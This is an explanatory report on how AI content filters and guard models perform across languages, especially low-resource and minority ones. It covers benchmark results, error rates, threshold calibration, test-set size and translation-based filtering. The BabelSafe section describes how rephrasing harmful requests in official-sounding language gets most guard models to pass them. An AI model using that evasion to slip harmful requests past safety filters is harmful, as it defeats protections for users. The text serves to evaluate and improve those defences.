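These were all small models, and larger ones have improved a lot. In *TLUE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on 11,528 Tibetan questions covering 67 subjects, adapted from a Chinese set called CMMLU. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 36% right, while guessing at random would get 25%. In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) included 1,500 questions from CMMLU in a newer benchmark, CMiLBench, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 82% of them right in Tibetan. The two benchmarks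 use different translations and selections of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in scores.

CMiLBench has 24,663 test items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur across 17 tasks. More than half were translated from Chinese benchmarks, and language experts corrected the translations line by line. About a third come from local materials, such as language exams and texts on history, folklore and traditional medicine. The rest come from existing datasets, including MiLiC-Eval, an earlier benchmark of language skills that also covers Kazakh. Li and colleagues tested 14 models, with the instructions in Chinese and the questions in the minority language.

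On the general knowledge questions in Mongolian, Gemini scored 71%, while the other 13 models scored between 25% and 32%, so most were barely better than chance. In Tibetan, the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 16% and 28%. These small models matter more for filtering than Gemini does, because a filter has to check every message quickly and cheaply, so developers often build guard models on small language models.

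CMiLBench includes a task that requires models to sort texts into seven topics, which is the closest of its tasks to filtering. In Mongolian, five of the open models scored between 16% and 19%, while guessing would give about 14%. A model that can't tell what a text is about is very unlikely to notice that the text is harmful. A developer could run a topic test before spending money on labelled harmful examples, since they won't help much if the underlying model can't read the language.

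Most of these figures probably overstate how well models understand what people write. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on questions about the minorities' own history, culture and customs than on translated knowledge questions. Harmful messages can also depend on local references, so a model that doesn't understand them may fail to detect the harm.

### Multiple-choice questions about safety

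Both benchmarks also test safety with multiple-choice questions. TLUE has 11,435 of these in seven categories, such as illegal activities, mental health, and privacy and property. In one question, the model must pick which of three behaviours is illegal, and the correct answer is breaking the speed limit. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the questions from SafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark. Tibetan experts approved only 29% of the first drafts, then corrected the translations in two rounds.

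The questions in the Tibetan version of SafetyBench have two, three or four options, so guessing would get 36.7% right. Seven of the 13 models scored lower than that, including GPT-4o, with 32.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell from 80.4% on the original SafetyBench to 11.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 58.5%.

Gao and colleagues counted unusable replies as wrong, and there were many of them, so a model could score far below chance without preferring the dangerous answers. On the knowledge questions, under their stricter scoring rule, GPT-4o gave a usable answer only 52% of the time. It got 31% of those right, slightly above chance, but its overall score was 16%. The scoring rule also determined whether DeepSeek-R1 scored above chance on the safety questions. It got 24.3% when its reply had to mention exactly one option, which was not above chance, and 46.8% when the researchers ignored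 places where it had listed all the options.

CMiLBench has 1,555 safety questions per language, on discrimination, values, rights, commercial compliance and the safety of services. The average scores were 50% in Tibetan, 48% in Mongolian and 57% in Uyghur. The results tables give no chance level. A score of 50% would be well above chance if every question had four options, but no better than guessing if every question had two.

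The individual scores are odd enough to cast doubt on the test. The table compares six models' accuracy on general knowledge, where random guessing would get 25%, with their accuracy on safety.

| Model | Tibetan, knowledge | Tibetan, safety | Uyghur, knowledge | Uyghur, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 64% | 62% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 59% | 71% | 81% |
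| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 73% | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 66% | 31% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 31% | 25% | 69% |

Qwen2.5-32B scored close to chance on Tibetan knowledge questions but ranked second of 14 models on Tibetan safety. Its safety score was about half as high in Uyghur, which it reads a little better. Mistral 7B scored 69% on Uyghur safety and 19% on Mongolian safety (the Mongolian result is not shown in the table). Differences in understanding can't easily explain this pattern. The models may have had a bias, such as favouring one option letter, that happened to match the answer key in one language but not in another. Li and colleagues interpret the wide range of scores as a sign that safety training doesn't carry over reliably between these languages. That may also be true, but the scores are poor evidence for it.

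Even a real high score would not show that a model can filter free text. A model can correctly answer that speeding is illegal and still miss a passing remark about it in a long message. A multiple-choice question also makes it clear that the topic is safety and includes the right answer among its options. A filter has to find harmful messages without these hints, among ordinary messages that are mostly harmless and contain slang and spelling mistakes. Some of TLUE's questions are closer to this task, such as one about whether a short sentence contains a disrespectful word. But the benchmark reports accuracy for whole categories of questions, which doesn't give a filter's miss rate or false-positive rate.

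### What is public about filters in these languages

Neither AWS nor Microsoft lists Tibetan or Uyghur among the languages it tested its filters on. China's interim rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They also require AI-generated content to uphold "socialist values" and not be discriminatory. By January 2025, 302 services had completed the required filing. Wang and colleagues note that the rules on training data are broad enough to include minority languages but don't explicitly mention linguistic inclusivity, and they found no evidence of official pressure on companies to invest in these languages.

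Wang and colleagues also mention users' reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused to discuss Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen Square, and offered to talk about maths, coding or logic instead. These reports concern Tibet as a subject, so they don't show what happens when somebody writes about politics in Tibetan. They also don't show whether the model or a separate filter refused. A filter that can't read Tibetan could miss most of the Tibetan text that its political policy forbids, even if the policy is strict, and could block harmless text that contains a familiar name.

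TLUE and CMiLBench can't settle this, because they tested chat models rather than the filters around them. TLUE has no separate category for political content, and CMiLBench's closest task, "value alignment", measures agreement with answers from a Chinese safety benchmark. Neither includes Kazakh. MiLiC-Eval does, but it tests only language skills. So none of the three benchmarks has a safety score for Kazakh in Arabic script, the language that every model in Wang and colleagues' test struggled to identify.

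## How filters separate harmful from harmless text, and how their errors differ by language

A filter that can process a language must still separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Trained filters learn to do this from labelled examples, using whatever predicts the labels. That may be what a text does, or only the words that harmful texts tend to contain.

### Learning a boundary from examples

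The simplest trained filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a text and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(b + w₁ + w₂ + …),

where b is a starting value, each w is the weight of one word, and σ again converts any number into a probability. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the harmful examples and lowers the others.

Suppose the name of an ethnic minority occurs in 50 harmful training examples and only five harmless ones. Training might give the name a weight of 2.5, with b at −2 and ordinary words at zero. An announcement of the minority's spring festival then scores σ(0.5), or 0.62, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. A message telling a family to leave town before something happens to them contains no name or insult, so it scores σ(−2), or 0.12, and gets through. Both errors occur because the filter relies only on which words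 tend to accompany harm.

Current classifiers replace the word weights with an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, so a word can count differently in different sentences. Guard models built on language models work out a score in a similar way. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the formula for a guard whose verdict begins with the token "safe" or "unsafe":

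p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)),

where the z values are the model's raw scores for the two tokens. This equals σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), so if "unsafe" is ahead by 0.5, the probability is again 0.62. The operator can then set the threshold, for example at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

These models can represent much more than single words, but training still rewards any shortcut that fits the labels. The Qwen Team tried to remove one such shortcut from Qwen3Guard's training data by pairing unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This pair teaches the model that "make" is not a sign of harm, but not how to distinguish building a bomb from reading about one, because "bomb" appears only in the unsafe prompt. *BabelSafe* contains harder pairs, in which both prompts mention the same dangerous thing and differ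 only in purpose.

The mix of safe and harmful training examples also affects how strict a filter is. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, its filter became more permissive with borderline texts. A developer whose examples in one language are mostly harmful could therefore unintentionally make a filter stricter in that language.

### Same words, different purpose

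HateCheck, a set of English test cases that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a filter can tell apart texts that share a word but use it differently. One harmless case reads "We fought hard for queer rights", while a hateful one uses "queer" to demean the person it addresses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarizes the results for four models, two of them commercial services. The models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use among themselves), but almost all of those with harmless profanity. A likely reason is that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

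More data in a language doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. English has the most data of any language, yet Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The errors came partly from the labels in the datasets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

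Some harmful messages contain no suspicious words. A message asking a child to keep a chat secret from their mother might come from an older sibling planning a surprise or from an adult stranger, and a filter that receives only the message can't tell which. Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should recognize what a message does, such as asking for secrecy or demanding payment, because people do these things in every language, though in different words. This is plausible but untested. They found no public dataset in any language that contrasts such messages for grooming, coercion or scams, and most research on how groomers write uses English chat logs. A filter based on behaviour would also need access to more of people's private conversations.

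Missed harm and wrongly flagged speech can affect the same people. AfriHate (2025), a collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages labeled by native speakers, found that model performance depended heavily on the language. It also cites documented cases in the Global South where platforms failed to moderate at all, and others where they censored posts because of keywords taken out of context. But most research on wrongly flagged speech concerns English dialects, while most research on missed harm concerns low-resource languages. Few studies have measured both errors in the same languages with the same filters.

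### Five filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues did this for English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They took their test cases from HateCheck and from Multilingual HateCheck, a 2022 extension for which native-speaking experts wrote or validated cases in the ten other languages. They ran five openly available systems:

- HurtLex, a word list that its developers built semi-automatically by translating an Italian one into more than 50 languages
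- a toxicity classifier based on XLM-R, trained on 14 languages that include eight of the eleven
- Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters
- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters whose 17 training languages include all eleven.

The harmful cases were 138 to 145 statements of implicit hate per language, which demean a group without slurs, profanity or open insults. The harmless cases, 882 to 973 per language, resemble hate speech. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, some negate one, and others mention a group or contain profanity. A filter that relies on words should do badly on both kinds. Because the guard models are slow, they received a sample of about 418 harmless cases in nine of the languages.

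The table shows each system's lowest and highest results across the eleven languages. For Qwen3Guard, only the label "unsafe" counts as a flag, because the small version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten languages when "controversial" also counted.

| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0–53% | 54–100% | 0.43–0.53* |
| XLM-R classifier | 39–62% | 19–54% | 0.52–0.64 |
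| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23–50% | 15–72% | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20–31% | 9–77% | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 57–69% | 1–40% | 0.54–0.87 |

*Balanced accuracy, because the word list gives no score.

No system had both error rates below 20% in any language. The word list did no better than chance. When it caught implicit hate, this was largely because the text contained words such as "gay" or "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

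To measure how well people can separate these cases, Sabadin and colleagues used the labels that native speakers had given the cases when the developers built the test suites. They calculated the balanced accuracy of an individual annotator, which is the average of the share of hateful cases the annotator caught and the share of harmless ones the annotator passed. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, depending on the language. They then compared it with each system's AUC. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored lower by a margin too large to be chance, with gaps of 6 to 55 percentage points.

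This comparison favours the filters, because AUC measures how well they rank harmful texts above harmless ones, even if their threshold is badly placed. PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.87 in English, but at its actual threshold it caught 99.3% of the implicit hate and passed only 39.3% of the harmless cases. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.69, compared with 0.99 for English annotators.

The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. Still, 46 of the 50 non-English pairs also fell short. The four exceptions are not very impressive. Three are the guard models in French, where annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, with 0.85 against 0.90 for annotators.

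So these filters separate hateful from harmless cases much less well than native speakers do. Sabadin and colleagues also conclude that all five classify text largely by its surface form, but this is harder to establish. The three guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, whereas the study used them to moderate hate speech. Qwen3Guard may flag a quoted insult because its policy, which covers offensive language and insults, appears to require it. The hateful and harmless cases weren't matched pairs, so they differ in more than their purpose. A filter could also do badly because it processes the language poorly.

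All three authors have an interest in the conclusion. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops behavioural filters, the kind they recommend, and Kingston advises it. They didn't test a Tuteliq product, and they published every system's output for every case, so other researchers can check the figures.

### Larger models and the languages they did not help

In nine of the languages, the two larger guard models, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, both had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 for the small model to 0.59 for the larger ones. In Hindi, which the test suite writes in Latin letters, all three models scored 0.54.

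Native annotators classified most of the cases correctly in both Arabic (balanced accuracy 0.86) and Hindi (0.92). PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so a developer could truthfully list them as supported.

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small version. It missed 9% of implicit hate instead of 15%, and flagged 26% of harmless cases instead of 41%. In Arabic, it also flagged fewer harmless cases (29% instead of 43%) but missed more hate (63% instead of 50%), which an operator who looked only at the English results would not see. This comparison is the study's best evidence for the effect of size, because the two models belong to the same family, whereas PolyGuard also differs from both in its training.

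Hindi also shows that a single error rate can mislead. HurtLex lists its Hindi words in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so it matched nothing in the Latin-letter test cases. It flagged no harmless Hindi text, the best result in any language, but missed all of the hate. The three guard models also flagged a smaller share of harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, and missed a larger share of hate. If a company published only false-positive rates, its filter would appear to work best for Hindi speakers.

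Filters may still be able to process Hindi written in Latin script. The XLM-R classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi cases, although it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. The study had no Hindi cases in Devanagari for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the guard models' failure came from the script.

### One threshold, different errors

A filter is well calibrated across languages if a score of, say, 0.6 indicates about the same chance of harm in every language. One threshold can then serve them all. The XLM-R classifier was poorly calibrated across languages, since its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Sabadin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both.

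| | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score of a harmless case | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 42% | 58% |
| Implicit hate missed | 54% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.62 |

French speakers would see more hate get through, and Portuguese speakers would have more harmless messages blocked. Across all eleven languages, the classifier tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless cases (rank correlation −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect tradeoff). For the word list, the correlation was −0.91, because the number of useful entries in each language largely determined which error it made.

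The error rates in the two languages differ less than the typical scores might suggest. If "typical" means the median, more than half of the harmless French cases scored below 0.03, yet 42% scored above 0.5. When scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, a small rise in the share of high scores can sharply raise the median if it takes that share past one half.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that accepts a separate threshold for each category of harm, and thresholds by language would work the same way. The operator would collect harmless messages from native speakers, choose the threshold at which the filter flags, say, 10% of them, and check how many harmful messages it misses.

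Measuring a filter's false-positive rate in each language requires a reasonable number of harmless messages. If the filter flags 10 out of 100, its true false-positive rate could be from about 5.5% to 17%. The measurement also requires a language identifier that works.

The classifier's AUC in French is only 0.53, so no threshold would help much there. Catching three-quarters of the hate would probably mean flagging nearly three-quarters of the harmless cases. A separate threshold for each language would spread the classifier's two kinds of error more evenly between languages but wouldn't make it a good filter in any of them. PolyGuard would gain more from a separate threshold in English, where it ranks hateful cases above harmless ones fairly well but flags 61% of the harmless ones.

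### Guard models on RTP-LX

The most detailed public scores by language come from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless texts. The Qwen Team tested its own guard and several rivals on its prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports another test of many of the same guards, run by developers who were also promoting their own guard. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages | English, second run | Arabic, second run |
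|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 88.8 | 20.5 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 87.8 | 26.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 54.9 | 46.6 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 76.0 | 42.7 |

The two runs agree well enough to show that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode come much closer to their English scores in other languages than WildGuard and NemoGuard do. Llama Guard 3 scores almost the same in every language, but only because it scores poorly in all of them, including English.

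Wang and Li published a third table, which has the same WildGuard figures and lists their own model first, with an average of 97.3. Qwen3Guard 8B's Arabic score in loose mode is 88.1 in this table but 43.5 and 42.7 in the other two sources, so Wang and Li's Qwen3Guard figures are probably wrong.

An F1 score doesn't separate missed toxic texts from false alarms, but comparing the scores of Qwen3Guard's two modes shows roughly how many toxic texts loose mode catches. Loose mode passes the "controversial" texts that strict mode flags, so it can't raise more false alarms than strict mode. In Arabic, strict mode's F1 of 88.4 means it raises at most about 26 false alarms for every 100 toxic texts. With that limit on false alarms, loose mode's F1 of 43.5 means it catches between 28% and 35% of the toxic texts. The same calculation for English gives 60% to 70%.

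So switching from strict to loose mode weakens protection much more in Arabic. An operator might switch after complaints about too many blocked messages in English, and the filter would then miss about two-thirds of toxic Arabic prompts. Qwen3Guard can evidently detect toxicity in Arabic, but it labels much of it "controversial".

The scores for responses look very different. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that WildGuard had an F1 of 78.0 on the Arabic responses in RTP-LX, nearly as high as the 82.2 it scored in English. This is weak evidence that WildGuard reads Arabic well, because F1 depends on how many of the texts are toxic. If 64% of the responses were toxic, a filter that flagged every response would also score 78. A filter's F1 on one set of texts is therefore a poor guide to its F1 on another, even in the same language.

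### Eleven guards on BabelSafe

*BabelSafe* compares ten open guard models and a commercial service from OpenAI on prompts and responses in 13 language settings. It takes rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines, such as the EU AI Act, and uses language models to write texts that break or respect them. A "seed" prompt breaks a rule fairly directly. A "refined" prompt presents the same violation as a professional or bureaucratic request, and its harmless counterpart mentions the forbidden thing for a legitimate purpose.

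Most guards caught far fewer of the harmful prompts once they were refined. PolyGuard's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.21, and Qwen3Guard 8B's from 0.44 to 0.04. The guards also flagged very few of the harmless refined prompts. PolyGuard's false-positive rate was 2%, and Qwen3Guard's rounded to zero. These prompts mention dangerous things on purpose, so guards that simply reacted to dangerous words should have flagged many of them. The guards apparently let through nearly everything in official-sounding language, which is also a kind of reliance on surface form, though more on tone than on vocabulary.

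Part of the low recall is unrelated to language. Many of the rules concern duties such as human oversight or the labelling of AI-generated content, which ordinary guards were not trained to enforce. The best of the eleven, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, had a recall of 0.94 on seed prompts and 0.72 on refined ones, but it received the relevant rule along with each text, and most of the others did not. *BabelSafe*'s own guard had even higher recall, but it was trained on examples from the same rules and templates.

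*BabelSafe* gives scores by language only for its own 7-billion-parameter guard, which had an F1 between 0.95 and 0.99 on seed prompts in all 13 settings. It therefore doesn't show whether the eleven other guards fail more in some languages. All the languages it covers are well documented, so even scores by language for every guard wouldn't show how they perform in a low-resource language.

### Native-authored and translated test sets

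PolyGuard's developers also published a benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, that relies largely on translated text. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that PolyGuard scored 88.9 on the English part and 85.4 on the Arabic part. On the native-authored hate speech in Sabadin and colleagues' study, PolyGuard's AUC was 0.87 in English and 0.59 in Arabic.

Translation can't account for the whole difference, because the two tests measure different things. PolyGuardPrompts covers many kinds of harmful request, while the other test covers implicit hate, which is harder to detect. But translated text often keeps the references and sentence patterns of the original, so a filter trained mainly on English and its translations may classify it more accurately than text Arabic speakers actually write. A developer who tests only on translations could miss a large drop in accuracy on text originally written in the language.

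A drawback of having native speakers write the cases is that the cases are no longer the same in every language. The French experts wrote cases that French annotators found very hard to agree on, so a filter's French error rate depends on the cases as well as the filter. Sabadin and colleagues compared each filter with annotators in the same language, which partly corrects for this because harder cases lower the human score too.

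*BabelSafe* tried to avoid translation by having language models write directly in each language. Five models then labelled the texts, and a text stayed in the benchmark only if at least four gave it the same label. One of the five, GPT-5, had also written some of the safe responses. When native speakers checked a sample, their individual judgments matched the labels 88% of the time for seed prompts and 73% for responses. The method is cheap, but it depends on models that write the language well, so it would be hard to use for Kazakh in Arabic script, which many models can't even identify.

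### How small test sets exaggerate gaps

A filter's measured error rates can differ between languages by chance, even if its true error rate is the same in all of them. Suppose a filter has a true miss rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a developer tests it on 100 harmful texts per language. It might miss 6 texts in one language and 15 in another. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this test 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst language.

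Ordinary statistics gives the same answer. With a true error rate *p* and *n* cases, the measured rate typically varies by

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of ten such measurements is about 3.08 times that, which is 9.2 points. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times as many cases to halve the gap. Adding languages makes it larger, since there are more chances of an extreme result.

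| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, the usual way to put a margin of error on such a figure, doesn't work well here. It draws new samples from the data many times and recalculates the result each time. In the simulations, its 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

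Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the results between languages thousands of times, which removes any real difference, and measures the gap that remains each time. If the observed gap is much larger than the shuffled gaps, the filter probably treats the languages differently. They also advise publishing the error rate and margin of error for every language, especially the worst-served one.

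By this test, the differences between languages in missed hate were larger than expected by chance. The 8B Qwen3Guard had a gap of 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, its gap was 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected by chance. PolyGuard had a gap of 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance.

However, neither of the larger guards differed more between languages in how often it wrongly flagged harmless text than chance would produce (a gap of 11.2 points against 11.6 by chance for Qwen3Guard, and 12.3 against 12.6 for PolyGuard). This weakens the study's claim that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers and fails to protect them. PolyGuard did flag more harmless cases in Arabic (69%) than in any other language, and it missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. But some language had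 to have the highest false-positive rate, and a gap this large would appear about half the time even if PolyGuard were equally likely to flag harmless text in all eleven languages. The study therefore has much stronger evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less than that it silences them more.

The number of test cases a developer needs depends on how small a difference in error rates the test should detect. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate. Detecting a 15% rate takes about 800. Harmful and harmless texts each require this many cases, so testing eleven languages for a 10-point difference on both kinds of text takes about 4,400 cases. A developer who wants to report each type of harm separately needs that many for each type.

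The cases also have to be independent. Each language in the study had around 140 implicitly hateful cases, but they came from only about 20 templates, with details such as the name of the group changed. A filter that misses one case from a template is likely to miss the others. The gap expected by chance was therefore about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. A developer who wants a more precise result should pay native speakers for new sentences before generating more variations of the old ones.

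## Translating the text before filtering it

English filters are usually the most accurate, because developers have more labelled examples in English than in any other language. A service without a good Amharic filter can therefore translate each Amharic message into English and run an English filter on the translation. This method, called translate-classify, needs no labelled Amharic examples, but it works only if the translation preserves the harmful meaning.

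### From the message to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a message in Amharic. A language identifier recognises the language, and a translation model writes an English version that the user never sees. An English classifier gives this version a harm score, and the system flags the message if the score is above a threshold. Messages in English skip translation. The chatbot's responses can go through the same steps, although translating a response delays its display.

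One threshold may not suit every language, even though the classifier always scores English text. Translation can soften an insult or make an ordinary remark sound rude, and it may do so more often for some languages than for others. The operator therefore still has to check the error rates in each language.

The main alternative is to classify the original text with a multilingual filter, which avoids translation errors but has to read the language. A third method, translate-judge, also translates the text but then asks a general-purpose language model whether it is toxic. (Developers can also translate English training examples to teach a filter other languages, but that filter then judges the original text.)

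### Seventeen languages with and without translation

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of the Basque Country compared these methods in 17 languages. They used ten datasets of human-written posts and comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. They combined five translation systems, including GPT-4o and Meta's dedicated translation model NLLB, with eight toxicity classifiers and a language-model judge to make 27 pipelines. They compared most of these by AUC.

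A classifier tends to do better on texts that resemble its training data. The researchers therefore separated "matching" classifiers, whose training data came from the same source as the test data, from classifiers trained on something else. Most low-resource languages have no matching classifier. Translation did better than the non-matching classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, and better than the matching ones in three of seven. The table shows the best AUC of each type in those seven languages.

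| Language | Matching classifier | Non-matching classifier | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Translation beat the matching classifier or came within 0.01 of it in every language except Russian. So in these languages, a good translator can make up for most of what an operator loses by having no matching training data.

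The comparison favours translation in some ways. The researchers picked the best pipeline of each type after seeing the results, and they had about 20 translation pipelines to choose from but only a few direct classifiers per language, with just one for Thai. An operator with no labelled data couldn't tell which of the 20 to use. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, though they again picked the best translator for each language.

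The direct classifiers were also fairly weak. In 13 of the 16 languages, the best non-matching classifier was the same small multilingual model. None of the direct classifiers was a recent guard model such as PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard, so the study doesn't show whether translation would beat those. It also tested only toxic language, which a polite request for dangerous instructions may not contain.

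### The languages with the least data

To find out when translation helps most, the researchers used one English classifier for all the translations and one multilingual classifier for all the originals. They compared the gain in AUC from translating with the number of documents each language has in FineWeb2, a large web collection that has about 428 million documents in German and 280,000 in Amharic. With all four translators they tested this way, the gain was larger in languages with more documents. It also rose with estimated translation quality, most steeply for NLLB.

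Low-resource minority languages have the fewest classifiers of their own, so their speakers would benefit most from translation, but machine translation also tends to be worst for these languages. The researchers warn that translating text before filtering it could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages.

Amharic doesn't fit the trend. It has by far the fewest documents of the 17 languages, but its best translation pipeline had the highest AUC, 0.99. The translator was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that probably doesn't translate Amharic better than GPT-4o translates French. The result comes from a single dataset of 1,501 texts. Perhaps the hateful texts in it differ so clearly from the harmless ones that even a rough translation is enough. The AUC may not be as high on other Amharic text.

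The results for the next six languages by number of documents (Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Hebrew and Hindi) are much harder to use because even their best AUCs were worse than chance, at 0.44 to 0.49 with translation and 0.38 to 0.46 without. In four of translation's 13 wins, both scores were worse than chance, as in Malayalam (0.45 with translation and 0.38 without).

The labels for these six languages may be wrong. The comments in five of them come from the same dataset, MACD. In all six, the highest AUC came from a version of the small Llama translator, while GPT-4o was best in nine of the other eleven languages. Reversed labels would produce this pattern, because the worst pipeline would then get the highest score. This is only a guess, and a poor match between the classifiers and the comments might also explain part of the pattern.

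Without these six languages, translation performed better in nine of ten, and all ten have at least 36 million documents. That is good evidence for translating languages with plenty of data. For languages with less data, the study has one excellent result, in Amharic, and six unreliable ones. Those six also make up most of the low end of the trend, so the claim that translation helps less in low-resource languages is plausible, but this study does not establish it well.

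The comparison with language-model judges has a similar weakness. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B judge texts with and without translation, and measured accuracy because the judge gives a label but no score. In six of seven low-resource languages, it was more accurate on the translation than on the original. An ordinary English classifier given the same translations was more accurate than the judge, also in six of the seven. If these are the seven languages with the fewest documents, they include the six with the strange AUCs. The judge was also a small model with no special training for the task, so larger judges may do better.

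### How translation changes the meaning

A translator can hide harm by choosing the wrong sense of a word. If it translates the Basque insult *uso* as "dove", the English classifier receives a harmless sentence about a bird. Many slurs and idioms have no English equivalent, and a literal translation of a threat may sound odd rather than threatening.

Dan and colleagues list dialects, code-switching and complicated word forms as other common causes of translation errors. If the language identifier returns only one language for a code-switched message, the whole message goes to the same translator, which may copy the words from the other language unchanged. The English classifier may not recognize those words. Dan and colleagues also note that translators sometimes add toxic content that wasn't in the original.

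A translation error is hardest to notice when the English reads well. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) examined Arabic tweets in which people said they were suicidal or showed clear symptoms of depression. Machine translation sometimes produced fluent English with a different meaning, and a self-harm filter applied only to the English could miss such a message. The study also found that common automatic measures of translation quality don't penalise these errors in proportion to their severity, so a translation system could score well on average and still mistranslate the messages a filter most needs to catch.

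Machine translators can also leave things out. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya – English Machine Translation Systems* (Abdelkadir et al., 2023) tested Google's, Microsoft's and Lesan's translators on extracts from 806 articles and found that mistranslation and omission were the most frequent errors. If a translator omits the one harmful clause in a long message, the classifier cannot detect it.

Machine translation has made errors with medical terms in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. According to the technology site Digital Trends, it has confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Digital Trends took these examples from an article in Rest of World, apparently Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026). The original source is probably *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare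 in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which covers medical translation errors in Amharic and Tigrinya, but Digital Trends doesn't name the study.

Digital Trends also doesn't give the direction of the translation, and a filter needs only translation into English. If the antibiotics error occurred in that direction, the filter would receive a nurse's question about a drip as a question about injecting someone with insecticide, and might well block it. The opposite error would turn a question about poisoning into one about medicine.

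Editing the text before translation may not help much. Nigatu and colleagues tried rephrasing the original sentence and translating it through a related language, but neither method reduced the clinical risk when the translator was poor.

### Translators that refuse

Many translation systems are now general-purpose language models trained to refuse harmful requests, so they may decline to translate a hateful message. The texts the filter is meant to catch are therefore the most likely to be left untranslated.

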